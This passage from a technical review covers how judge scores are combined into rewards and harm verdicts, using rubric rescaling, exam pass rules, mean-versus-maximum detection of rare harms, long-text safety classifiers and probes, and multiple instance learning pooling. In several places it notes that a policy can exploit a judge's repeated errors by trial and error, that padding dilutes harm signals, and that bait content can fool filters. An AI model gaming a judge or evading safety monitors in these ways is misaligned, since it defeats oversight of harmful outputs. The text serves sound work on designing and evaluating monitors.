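Fan, Wu and colleagues explain that dividing a criterion's score by a small gain magnifies the noise in that score. A small gain often means that the judge can barely tell whether a response meets the criterion, so it was useful that the criterion had less influence before rescaling. For example, a criterion with a gain of 2 and noise of 2 starts with half as much noise as one with a gain of 20 and noise of 4, but has five times as much after each is divided by its gain.

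The size of the drop may partly come from how the team rescaled the scores. They couldn't rescale a criterion that every response in a group met or every response failed, so those criteria kept their raw scores. Raw scores were on a much larger scale, so noise from these criteria could outweigh the rescaled scores. Such criteria appeared in 114 of 417 groups on PointRubric and 444 of 565 on RubricHub-6, where accuracy dropped most. When the team used probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, mixing the scales mattered less, and equalizing still lowered accuracy in all four cases, by 0.9 to 5.5 points. Equalizing therefore seems to lower accuracy, but probably by less than 15 points.

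The paper's own remedy, dual-center clipping, limits extreme scores without equalizing the gains. It pools a group's scores across all responses and criteria, then splits them into a low and a high cluster, whose medians become the limits. Scores below the lower median are raised to it, and scores above the upper median are lowered to it. The reward is the average of the clipped scores. This method gave the best result in every row of the table, though capping only the high scores did almost as well, with 1,004 correctly ranked groups overall against 1,007. As a GRPO reward for writing tasks, clipped scores raised Mistral's WritingBench result from 43.3 to 52.2, while raw scores raised it to 45.8.

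Clipping doesn't solve the rare-harm problem and could make it worse. It prevents any single criterion from changing the difference between two rewards by more than the distance between the limits divided by K, so even a very confident harm verdict counts for no more than a clear failure of style. The experiments couldn't show this drawback because their correct ranking depended only on how many criteria each response met.

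Importance weights don't reliably fix the imbalance either. PointRubric gives hard requirements three times the weight of soft ones. When Fan, Wu and colleagues used these weights both to define the correct ranking and to compute the reward, the weights still did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings and no better in two. A requirement's influence depends on its weight times its gain, and the designer chooses only the weight.

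### Requiring every part or averaging

Many exams use a conjunctive rule, which requires students to pass each part separately. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) examined one such exam at Heidelberg's medical faculty in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*. The 147 students took two written papers and a practical exam, each with a reliability above 0.75, and had to pass all three. The team used the scores and reliabilities to estimate how often the pass/fail decision matched students' true status.

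The agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.49. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The rule gave the right result for 96% of students, but mainly because nearly all of them were qualified. Per 1,000 students, the estimates come to:

| | Unqualified, failed | Unqualified, passed | Qualified, failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each part | 19 | 4 | 34 |
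| Up to three attempts at each part | 11 | 12 | 2 |

When students get one attempt, 82% of the unqualified ones fail the exam, but only 36% of those who fail are unqualified. Qualified students make up most of the failures because there are so many of them, even though only a small share fail. If only 2.3% of outputs were harmful, a harm check with these error rates would likewise flag mostly harmless outputs.

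Heidelberg allowed two retakes of each part, so students had to pass every part but could pass each one on any of three attempts. The rule was conjunctive across parts and disjunctive across attempts. With retakes, nearly all the qualified students who failed through bad luck pass, but so do just over half of the unqualified students. This estimate assumes that students learn nothing between attempts, so it overstates the problem for those who study before a retake.

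Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, compared conjunctive and compensatory rules in simulations that drew on grades from first-year psychology students in Rotterdam. The simulated students took eight or twelve tests, graded from 1 to 10. The table averages results over different numbers of retakes, levels of test reliability and correlations between tests.

| Rule | Wrong decisions | Qualified students failed | Unqualified students passed |
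|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 62% |
| Mean of at least 5.5, no grade below 5 | 26% | 26% | 29% |
| Every grade at least 5.5 | 24% | 31% | 21% |
| Mean of at least 6.5 | 23% | 5% | 44% |
| Mean of at least 6.5, no grade below 5 | 23% | 20% | 28% |
| Every grade at least 6.5 | 10% | 42% | 7% |

Averaging makes fewer mistakes overall at a pass mark of 5.5, and the conjunctive rule, which requires every grade to reach the mark, makes fewer at 6.5. These totals are misleading because they depend on how many students are qualified. Averaging passes 62% of students whose true average is below 5.5, but there are too few of them to add much to the total. The conjunctive rule fails 42% of students who could truly earn 6.5 on every test, but they are also few. The last two columns depend less on these numbers, and they show that averaging passes too many unqualified students and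 the conjunctive rule fails too many qualified ones. Yocarini counted a student as qualified if their true scores would pass under the rule being tested, so the figures show how much noise affects each rule's decisions, but not which standard is right.

Douglas's dissertation, *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, introduced the method that Möltner and colleagues used. It found that adding scores performed well in almost all simulated conditions, while "and" and "or" rules often gave opposite results. Combining closely related tests made decisions more reliable. Yocarini summarizes later work by Douglas and Mislevy, in which the conjunctive ("and") rule made more errors of both kinds than the compensatory (additive) rule, and the gap widened as the number of tests grew.

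"And", "or" and "mean" rules also select very different numbers of people. McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014) studied this for gifted programs in *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*. If 10% of students pass each of three unrelated tests, an "and" rule admits 0.1% of students and an "or" rule admits 27%. Yocarini reports that McBee and colleagues found errors to be more common when tests were less reliable or less correlated.

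Setting each pass mark separately puts more people close to at least one of them. Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021), in *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, illustrate this with pass marks one standard deviation below the mean. With one test, about 9% of people score within 0.2 standard deviations of the pass mark, where a little luck could change the result. With two uncorrelated tests, about 16% are that close to the boundary between passing and failing. They estimate that with ten tests, about half of those who pass are unreliably classified, even if the tests are highly correlated. That estimate is based only on where scores fall, not on how precise the tests are, so it is too pessimistic for very precise tests.

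Yocarini cites a 1962 result by Lord that strict separate pass marks are not the best rule for noisy scores, even if a qualified person must truly meet every standard. Letting high marks partly offset low ones can help, in part because a high mark on a related test suggests that a low mark was bad luck. This supports softening the minimum for a chain of similar reasoning steps. The argument is weaker for a medical answer, where clear writing is hardly evidence that a dose is safe.

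### Where the comparison with exams breaks down

Yocarini's simulations assume that students behave the same way under every rule, though she notes that real students might shift their study time. A policy in training changes over hundreds or thousands of updates, in a direction set by the rule, so an error rate measured before training may not hold afterwards. The policy's output also often determines how many steps or claims the judge will score, whereas examinees don't write their own test.

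Classical test theory mostly treats measurement error as random, so it tends to cancel out over many questions, but model judges repeat many of their mistakes. In Zhu's study, five of 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. A policy with thousands of attempts can find such weak spots by trial and error, while a student with three attempts cannot. High reliability doesn't prevent this, because a judge that always overrates the same phrase, such as "Thank you." in *Stop Summation*, is still consistent.

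Effective weights also change during training. In the ten-criterion example, if the policy learned to pass the nine ordinary criteria 99% of the time, all ten would have the same variance, and the harm criterion would supply its nominal 10% of the total variance. Until then, the other criteria dominate the updates. Even if the harm rate rose tenfold, to 10%, while the ordinary pass rates stayed at one half, the harm criterion would supply only about 4% of the variance. A developer who wants to know what a reward is teaching therefore has to recalculate the effective weights and the judge's error rates on outputs from the current policy.

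## How well each rule detects one rare harm among many segments

A combining rule can also be treated as a statistical test for harm. The judge's scores are noisy, so the rule detects a harmful segment only if the output's combined score stands out from those of harmless outputs.

Suppose the judge gives each segment a harm score, where higher is worse, so taking the maximum corresponds to taking the minimum of quality scores. Harmless segments' scores follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful segments' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by *d*. A harmful segment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.8% of the time at *d* = 4, but only 76% of the time at *d* = 1. For now, assume that the judge's errors on different segments are independent.

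### One serious harm against many mild ones

If *k* of *n* segments are harmful, they add *kd* to the sum of the scores. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √n, because the variances of independent scores add up. Measured in units of its own noise, the mean therefore shifts by

k × d / √n

To raise a false alarm on only 5% of harmless outputs, the mean's cutoff has to be 1.645 of these units.

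The maximum needs a cutoff *c* that the highest of *n* harmless scores rarely exceeds. If Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal score falls below *c*, all *n* harmless scores do so with probability Φ(c)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.95 gives *c* = 3.28 for a hundred segments. As *n* grows, the cutoff rises roughly as √(2 ln n), which is very slow. The maximum then catches a harmful output with probability

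1 − Φ(c − d)^k × Φ(c)^(n − k)

Two outputs of a hundred segments give opposite results:

| Harmful segments | Caught by the mean | Caught by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 serious harm (*d* = 4) | 11% | 77% |
| 25 mild harms (*d* = 1) | 80% | 27% |

The single harm moves the mean by only 0.4 units. For the mean to catch it 80% of the time, *d* would have to be about 25, compared with 4.1 for the maximum. Neither rule is the better detector in general, because the mild harms together move the mean by 2.5 units, while each one alone is too weak to clear the maximum's cutoff very often.

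Length hurts both rules, though by different amounts. For a single harm with *d* = 4:

| Segments | Shift in the mean | Cutoff for the maximum | Caught by the mean | Caught by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 2.57 | 35% | 93% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 3.28 | 11% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 3.88 | 6% | 57% |

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows when each kind of test is best as *n* becomes very large. The paper's pooled test adds up squared scores, so it combines weak evidence from many places much as the mean does. It is close to optimal when at least about √*n* of the scores carry a signal, or 100 harmful segments in 10,000. The maximum is optimal when no more than about the fourth root of *n* do, or 10 in 10,000. Between these limits, higher criticism, described below, does better than both.

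### False alarms and the bias towards short outputs

The maximum did well in these examples because its cutoff rose with length. Many systems instead apply one fixed cutoff to every segment and reject the output if any segment fails. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, this rule rejects 10% of harmless ten-segment outputs and 63% of harmless hundred-segment outputs.

Bringing the second figure down to 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per segment. The cutoff then rises from 2.33 to 3.28, and a harmful segment with *d* = 4 scores above it 76% of the time instead of 95%.

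A reward without a cutoff can also penalize length. Suppose every segment is equally good and the judge's quality scores differ only by standard normal noise. The expected minimum is −1.54 for ten segments and −2.51 for a hundred. If a ten-segment answer and a hundred-segment answer are in the same GRPO group, the shorter one has the higher minimum 91% of the time, because the lowest of the 110 scores is ten times as likely to fall in the longer answer. An uncorrected minimum therefore teaches brevity even when the extra segments are as good as the rest. The mean doesn't have this bias, because its expected noise is zero at any length.

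A designer can correct for length by adding back the amount by which noise alone is expected to lower the minimum, which is 1.54 for ten segments and 2.51 for a hundred. This makes harmless answers of different lengths comparable, but it also brings back some dilution. A harmful segment scored −4 gives a ten-segment answer a corrected reward of −2.46. If the policy pads the answer to a hundred segments, the reward rises to −1.49, although the harmful segment hasn't changed. The padding helps much less than it would under a mean. The correction is unnecessary if the designer compares only outputs with similar numbers of segments.

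The correction also requires knowing how the judge scores harmless segments, particularly how often it makes extreme mistakes. Real judges' scores may not follow a normal distribution, so a designer has to set the cutoff from measured scores on harmless outputs instead of from a formula. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so they don't generally carry over from one agent to another. It recommends checking a random sample of the new agent's runs. A judge's error rates can also shift as a policy changes during training, so the policy's new outputs need the same check.

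### When the judge's errors are correlated

A judge who dislikes an answer's style may mark all its segments down together. If the errors on any two segments correlate at ρ, the mean carries only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred segments are worth fewer than five. A cutoff set for independent errors would then reject 36% of harmless outputs instead of 5%. With the cutoff corrected, the mean catches the twenty-five mild harms only 14% of the time, down from 80%.

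The same correlation hurts the maximum much less. With a corrected cutoff, its chance of catching the single serious harm hardly changes. With the fixed cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of segments, the share of harmless outputs rejected falls from 63% to about 43%, because the judge makes just as many false flags but they cluster in fewer outputs.

Arias-Castro and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier work, which is to transform the scores so that their noise becomes independent. This requires knowing the pattern of correlation. When an error is shared by a whole answer, a simple version is to subtract the answer's median score from each segment's score. One serious harm still stands out afterwards, but mild harms in twenty-five of a hundred segments are harder to detect, because a harsh judge and an answer with slight faults in many places produce similar scores.

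Adding judges also reduces noise. If *m* judges make independent errors, averaging their scores for each segment multiplies *d* by √m. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, so by the formula above they are equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges. Averaging all ten would therefore raise a *d* of 2 to about 3.7, instead of the 6.3 expected from independent errors. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had more strongly correlated errors, at 0.36 to 0.39. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same formula to nine judges from seven model families and found them equivalent to about two independent judges.

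### Averaging only the worst segments

Several rules lie between the mean and the maximum, including the mean of the worst *k* segments. For answer B, with nine segments at 0.9 and one at 0, the mean of the worst two is 0.45, well below A's 0.80. Adding ten more good segments doesn't change this score.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, averages the worst share of the scores instead of a fixed number. At a share of 20%, B's worst two segments again give it a score of 0.45. After ten more good segments, the worst 20% contains four segments and the score rises to 0.675. Like the mean, conditional value at risk therefore dilutes a single harm as the output grows. A fixed *k* avoids this dilution but keeps the bias against length, because the worst *k* of many noisy scores tend to be lower than the worst *k* of a few.

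A low quantile, such as the fifth-worst score, discards more information. In a hundred-segment output, one harmful segment can move the fifth-worst score only as far as the fourth-worst score among the other segments. In the noise model, that is a change of about 0.1, whether *d* is 4 or 40. This insensitivity to a single extreme score limits the effect of a judge's occasional blunders, but it also makes the quantile miss a lone harm.

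An approximate calculation suggests that the mean of the worst five segments would catch the harm in each of the two 100-segment outputs above about half the time. A designer who knows which kind of harm to expect would do better with a different rule, but unlike the mean or the maximum, this one doesn't fail badly on either kind.

In reinforcement learning, conditional value at risk usually applies to whole outputs instead of segments. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes methods that optimize the average reward of the worst α% of outcomes. Their main difficulty is wasted sampling, since a simple version with α set to 5 discards 95% of what the policy writes. Averaging the worst few segments of each output avoids this waste because it uses every output.

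### Higher criticism

The statistician John Tukey illustrated higher criticism with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 12.5. Tukey suggested testing whether the number of significant results is surprising.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea from one significance level to many. For segments, the procedure has three steps:

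1. Convert each harm score to a p-value, the probability that a harmless segment would score at least that high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₙ₎.
3. For each position *i*, up to a chosen limit such as half the segments, compare the observed share i/n with the expected share p₍ᵢ₎, and keep the largest standardized excess:

HC = max over i of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎ × (1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

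Suppose the six highest scores in a hundred-segment output are 2.7, 2.6, 2.5, 2.4, 2.3 and 2.2, and the other 94 average zero. The maximum doesn't flag this output, because 2.7 is below 3.28. The mean doesn't either, because its shift is 1.47 and its cutoff is 1.645. But only about 1.4 harmless segments in a hundred should score 2.2 or more, and here six do. At the sixth position, the formula gives

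10 × (0.06 − 0.0139) / √(0.0139 × 0.9861) ≈ 3.9

A harmless output of this length would reach such a value only about 1.5% of the time, by Donoho and Jin's approximation. This figure is for a refined version of the statistic that ignores p-values below 1/n. In the original version, the smallest p-value alone pushes the statistic above 4 in about 5% of harmless outputs, which hides the other segments' evidence.

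Higher criticism has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know in advance how many segments are harmful or how large *d* is. Donoho and Jin describe rarity by an exponent β, where n^(1 − β) segments are harmful, and strength by *r*, where d = √(2r ln n). For β between ½ and ¾, higher criticism succeeds in the limit if r > β − ½, and no test can succeed below that boundary. The maximum has a stricter requirement, r > (1 − √(1 − β))². For rarer harms, the two boundaries coincide. The gap isn't large. With 40 harmful segments among 10,000, the formulas put the boundary at *d* ≈ 1.35 for higher criticism and 1.58 for the maximum.

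They also proved that Fisher's method, which multiplies all the p-values, fails throughout this range. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so noise from thousands of harmless segments outweighs the signal from the few harmful ones. A product is therefore strict only when harmless segments reliably score close to 1.

These results concern very large *n*. For one weak signal that higher criticism detects in theory, Donoho and Jin calculated that ten billion tests would still give an expected signal of only 2.29, below the 2.50 typical of pure noise. An answer with a hundred segments is far from that limit, and the maximum detects a single lethal dose about as well as higher criticism does. Higher criticism is more useful for moderate faults scattered through an answer. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) uses it this way, testing each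 sentence of an article separately to detect whether a few came from someone other than the language model.

As a training reward, higher criticism would also need regular recalibration, because its p-values depend on how harmless segments score.

### Measured dilution in long texts

Many safety classifiers read a whole text at once and return one verdict. Dilution still occurs, even though no designer has chosen a rule for combining the text's parts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers on unsafe passages placed in neutral Wikipedia text. As the texts grew from 256 to about 32,000 words, the share of unsafe texts they caught fell from 76% to 25%, while their average accuracy on safe texts hardly changed.

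To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the team filled other texts of the same lengths with repeated copies of the unsafe passage. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original drop came from the shrinking share of unsafe text. In six of the classifiers, attention to the unsafe passage at the point of classification fell by a factor of three to five.

The obvious remedy is to cut the text into chunks, judge each one separately and flag the text if any chunk is unsafe. This is the maximum rule with a fixed cutoff, and its false alarms grew with the number of chunks. The table gives the average share of safe texts that six classifiers flagged:

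| Length of text | 64-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 22% (4 chunks) | 14% (1 chunk) |
| 4,096 words | 44% (64 chunks) | 22% (8 chunks) |
| 32,768 words | 75% (512 chunks) | 35% (64 chunks) |

Ordinary text might produce more false alarms than this, because the team had removed any Wikipedia passage that a set of classifiers flagged.

On the longest texts, splitting the text into 256-word chunks still raised F1 for detecting unsafe texts from 40 to 78. On the shortest texts, reading the whole text at once worked slightly better. But with 256-word chunks, the classifier also wrongly flagged 45% of safe texts at the longest length. In this benchmark, 58% of the texts were unsafe. If only 1% of outputs were harmful, the same false-positive rate would make about 98% of the flags false, even if the classifier caught every harm.

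Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found the same trade-off in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations at each token and combine the results into one score. The team set the cutoffs on short prompts, then tested the probes on much longer ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

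| How the probe combines token scores | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with learned weights, used with maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Trained and used with maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of averages over 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probes differ in more than their combining rule, and the maximum's false alarm rate varied widely. One version that added up 20 separate maxima flagged 82% of harmless prompts. Even so, the results match the calculation in that the mean loses the signal and a maximum with a cutoff set on short texts raises too many false alarms on long ones.

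The last row suggests a useful compromise between averaging and taking the maximum: average the scores over neighboring tokens, then take the highest average. Harmful text usually fills several tokens in a row, so a local average reduces noise without mixing in much harmless text, and the maximum picks out the worst window. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced this rule for probes. For a reward, the equivalent would be to average a judge's scores over adjacent sentences and take the lowest average. Gildenblat, Ben-Shaul and colleagues (2020), in *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning*, approach the same problem in medical images by favoring the model's more certain scores.

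Language models used as judges also miss harmful sentences in long texts. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three small models to list the harmful sentences in a numbered text. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. As the text grew, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences and wrongly listed more harmless ones. Their estimates of how many sentences were harmful stayed close to the truth, so their errors were mostly in identifying which ones.

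Judging each sentence alone avoids this dilution but raises many false alarms. On a dataset of toxic comments, Llama-3-8B caught 98% of the toxic sentences when it classified them one at a time, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. If those errors were independent, a rule that rejects a text for any flagged sentence would reject practically every harmless text of twenty sentences.

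Judges of agents are also less accurate on long runs. On the longest quarter of runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), their accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower when judging single steps and 11 to 22 points lower when locating the first error. In the noise model, *d* therefore shrinks as outputs grow, so detection rates calculated for a constant *d* are too high for long runs.

Length isn't always the main difficulty, though. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared model judges with human experts on several kinds of long document. Without a rubric or reference, the judge GLM-5.1 agreed with the experts on 75% of content comparisons for scientific surveys, which averaged about 29,000 tokens, but on only 51% of comparisons for systematic reviews of about 4,800 tokens. The survey comparisons assessed overall quality and the review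 comparisons assessed depth of insight, so the task mattered more than the length. Neither task involved finding one bad passage, the case where the evidence for dilution is strongest.

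## Learning segment scores and weights from whole-output labels

In the comparisons so far, a judge had already scored every segment. But a developer may have to train that judge from labels for whole outputs. If a reader reports that a medical answer was dangerous, the label doesn't identify the segment at fault, so the reward model has to learn this from many labeled outputs. The combining rule then also determines which segment scores are corrected in response to each label, as noted in the first section.

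### The multiple instance setting

Multiple instance learning (MIL) studies this problem. It calls the whole output a bag and its segments instances, and only the bags carry labels. "Positive" refers to the class one is looking for, so a positive segment here is a harmful or mistaken one. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is:

bag label = max(label₁, …, labelₙ), where 1 means positive and 0 means negative

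Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, stress that positive and negative labels carry different amounts of information. A negative label means that every segment is harmless, while a positive label means only that at least one is harmful. For an output with twenty segments, a positive label leaves over a million possible combinations of harmful and harmless segments. A learner narrows these down by comparing outputs, since a kind of segment that also appears in harmless outputs can't be harmful.

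The witness rate is the share of instances in a positive bag that are themselves positive. If only one of a hundred segments contains a lethal dose, the witness rate is 1%. The lower the rate, the more harmless segments a model could mistake for the cause of the label.

The standard assumption doesn't fit every harm, because two pieces of information may be harmless separately but dangerous together. Raff and Holt tested this case with artificial bags that were positive only if they contained two particular kinds of item. A network that takes the maximum of the item scores ranked the positive bags below the negative ones, although it had been almost perfect when one kind of item was enough to make a bag positive.

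### What each pooling function trains

MIL's name for the combining rule is the pooling function. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the estimated probabilities that each segment is harmful. The pooling function turns them into one score *y* for the whole output, and training reduces the gap between *y* and the label *t*, which is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one:

loss = −t × log y − (1 − t) × log(1 − y)

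The correction to segment *i*'s score is the product of two factors, ∂loss/∂y and ∂y/∂yᵢ. The first is the same for every segment in an output and pushes scores up in harmful outputs and down in harmless ones. The second comes from the pooling function and determines how much of that push each segment receives.

| Pooling function | Output score y | Gradient ∂y/∂yᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n | 1/n |
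| Maximum | max(y₁, …, yₙ) | 1 for the highest score, 0 for the rest |
| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − y₁) × … × (1 − yₙ) | (1 − y) / (1 − yᵢ) |
| Linear softmax | Σ yⱼ² / Σ yⱼ | (2yᵢ − y) / Σ yⱼ |
| Exponential softmax | Σ yⱼe^(yⱼ) / Σ e^(yⱼ) | (1 − y + yᵢ) × e^(yᵢ) / Σ e^(yⱼ) |
| Attention | Σ wⱼyⱼ / Σ wⱼ | wᵢ / Σ wⱼ |

In the last row, a separate part of the network learns the weights *w*. For a made-up output with four segments scored 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the first five functions give:

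| Pooling function | Output score | Gradient at 0.6 | Gradient at 0.4 | Gradient at each 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy-or | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Linear softmax | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| Exponential softmax | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) analyzes these gradients, except for noisy-or. If the output is harmful, the mean raises all four scores equally, so harmless segments come to look harmful. The maximum raises only the highest score, so if the segment at 0.4 is also harmful, it gets no correction and the model may never learn to recognize it. The exponential softmax also raises every score, but it raises the low ones less.

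The linear softmax is the only one of the five that lowers some scores in a harmful output. It raises every segment score above half the output score and lowers the rest, which drives scores towards 0 and 1. In a harmless output, it pushes all scores towards half the output score, and with repeated updates they shrink to zero.

The team tested the functions on sound recordings. The training labels listed which of 17 vehicle and warning sounds each ten-second recording contained, but not when they occurred. The table shows how well each system identified the sounds in a test recording and how well it located them second by second.

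| Pooling function | Identifying sounds (F1) | Locating: precision | Locating: recall | Locating: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3% | 49.0% | 27.7% | 35.4% |
| Mean | 50.0% | 36.0% | 48.5% | 41.3% |
| Linear softmax | 49.5% | 45.6% | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5% | 38.2% | 48.6% | 42.8% |
| Attention | 49.2% | 36.8% | 44.2% | 40.1% |

Each rule's errors reflect its gradients. The maximum missed most of the sounds, while the mean, the exponential softmax and attention raised many false alarms. Only the linear softmax balanced misses against false alarms. Its lead in F1 disappeared when Wang, Li and Metze trained larger networks on two million recordings, though it still had the lowest overall error rate.

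Noisy-or did much worse than the maximum in a speech recognition experiment, although it looks like the most principled choice. If segments are independent, it gives the exact probability that at least one is harmful. It is the product rule from earlier sections, applied to harm instead of quality. In *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018), the same team trained networks to recognize speech sounds from labels that listed only which sounds occurred in each utterance. The error rate was 40.7% with the maximum and 91.5% with noisy-or.

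The cause was the length of the recordings. For one sound that did occur, the noisy-or network gave each of 130 time frames a probability of only about 0.02. These combine to 1 − 0.98¹³⁰ ≈ 0.93, so the network had nearly matched the label without locating the sound in any frame. By the formulas above, each frame then gets an upward push of about 0.08, whereas the maximum would give its top frame a push of 50. The problem did not show in whole-recording scores. For identifying which of the 17 vehicle and warning sounds a recording contained, noisy-or had an F1 of 49.6% and the maximum had 50.1%. A developer who trains a step scorer through a product therefore needs at least some segment labels to check it, especially when outputs are long.

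### Whether attention finds the right segments

Attention is appealing for reward models because the weights could learn that a dosage matters more than a greeting. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, introduced the best-known version because the maximum and the mean are fixed in advance and can't adapt to a task. Their network turns each segment into a list of numbers hₖ, called an embedding, and takes a weighted average:

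z = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, with aₖ = exp(wᵀ tanh(Vhₖ)) / Σ exp(wᵀ tanh(Vhⱼ))

The network learns *w* and *V* along with its other parameters, and a final classifier judges the whole output from *z*. This design has no segment scores. Ilse and colleagues proposed reading the segment weights instead, reasoning that high weights should mark the segments that triggered a positive label.

Later tests give reasons to doubt this. Raff and Holt built training data in which positive bags contained a positive item that was slightly hard to recognize, and every negative bag contained a conspicuous bait item. A network could therefore succeed by looking for positive items or by calling a bag positive whenever the bait was missing. At test time, they moved the bait to the positive bags. The attention network and three other popular designs had classified the training bags perfectly, but now ranked every positive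 bag below every negative one. The network that takes the maximum of item scores passed the test, as did CausalMIL, a less common method that infers a label for each item.

Real data rarely contain such a perfect bait, so the test shows what these networks can learn but not how often they learn it. Security filters have a similar weakness. Raff and Holt cite "good word" attacks, in which spammers and malware writers add harmless content to evade a filter, and report that such attacks have worked on commercial antivirus software. For a reward model, the bait could be advice to see a doctor. If harmless medical answers nearly always include this advice and harmful ones rarely do, a network may learn to treat it as proof that an answer is harmless.

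Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, examined where the weights enter the calculation. In attention pooling and a variant called additive pooling, the weights multiply the embeddings before any classification takes place. In conjunctive pooling, the network first scores each segment and then weights the scores. On artificial bags of handwritten digits, the F1 scores, averaged over classes, were:

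| Method | Weights multiply | Whole bags | Single instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | embeddings | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| TransMIL (repeated attention) | embeddings | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Additive | embeddings | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Conjunctive | instance scores | 0.79 | 0.64 |

TransMIL was the best of the four at classifying bags and the worst at classifying instances. Jang and Kwon explain that attention weights depend on the whole bag, so if a model applies these weights before classifying, its prediction for an instance can draw on information from outside that instance. They prove that, under their definitions, conjunctive pooling can learn correct instance labels when instances depend on one another, while the designs that weight embeddings can't.

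This proof gives little assurance for language models, because it also requires each instance's score to depend on that instance alone. A language model processes each segment together with the text before it, so a reward model built on one breaks this condition. This is often unavoidable, because nobody can judge a step such as "so the total is 12" without the earlier steps. In a test on artificial web-traffic data, a recurrent network added information from neighboring time points. The quality of instance predictions fell from 0.676 to 0.523 when this information fed into the predictions, and rose to 0.714 when it fed only into the weights. The sound networks of Wang, Li and Metze also break the condition, because they include a recurrent layer. They raised many false alarms even though they weighted finished scores, as in conjunctive pooling.

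Their gradient analysis suggests one cause of those false alarms. For attention, the gradient with respect to a weight is (yᵢ − y) / Σ wⱼ. In a harmless output, training can therefore lower the overall score either by lowering the segment scores or by moving weight away from the segments that score high. A harmless segment can then keep a high harm score because its weight is close to zero. In one recording without any bus noise, the network gave many frames a high probability of a bus but put most of the attention weight on other frames, so its verdict on the whole recording was still correct.

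### Low witness rates

A low witness rate makes all of this harder. Certainty pooling, which Gildenblat and colleagues designed for such cases, modifies the maximum. The network scores each instance several times with random parts of itself switched off, and the spread σₖ of those scores shows how unsure it is. The output score is the ordinary score of the instance with the highest value of

yₖ / (σₖ + ε)

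where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An instance scored 0.7 with a spread of 0.05 therefore beats one scored 0.9 with a spread of 0.3.

The first test used bags of a hundred handwritten digits, and each positive bag contained exactly one 9. With 50 to 150 training bags, neither certainty pooling nor attention produced a good model in more than a few runs. Certainty pooling did better than attention with 200 to 300 bags, and attention caught up at 350 to 500. At a witness rate of 10%, both had been nearly perfect with 200 bags. The second test used microscope slides of lymph nodes, and most slides with tumor tissue had a witness rate well under 1%. Certainty pooling performed best at every training size, up to the full 270 slides. These results average the best ten of twenty runs, so a developer who trains once should expect worse results.

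Certainty can't correct a mistake that the network makes consistently. If the network always scores a particular drug name as harmless, its repeated scores will agree even though they are wrong.

### Finding the wrong step from the final answer

Jia and colleagues trained their step scorer from final-answer labels using an application of MIL they call Learnable Credit Assignment (LCA). The bag is a whole solution, and an instance is a prefix, meaning the solution up to a given step. A prefix is positive if it contains an error. They label prefixes instead of single steps because a step that builds on an earlier mistake has no clear label.

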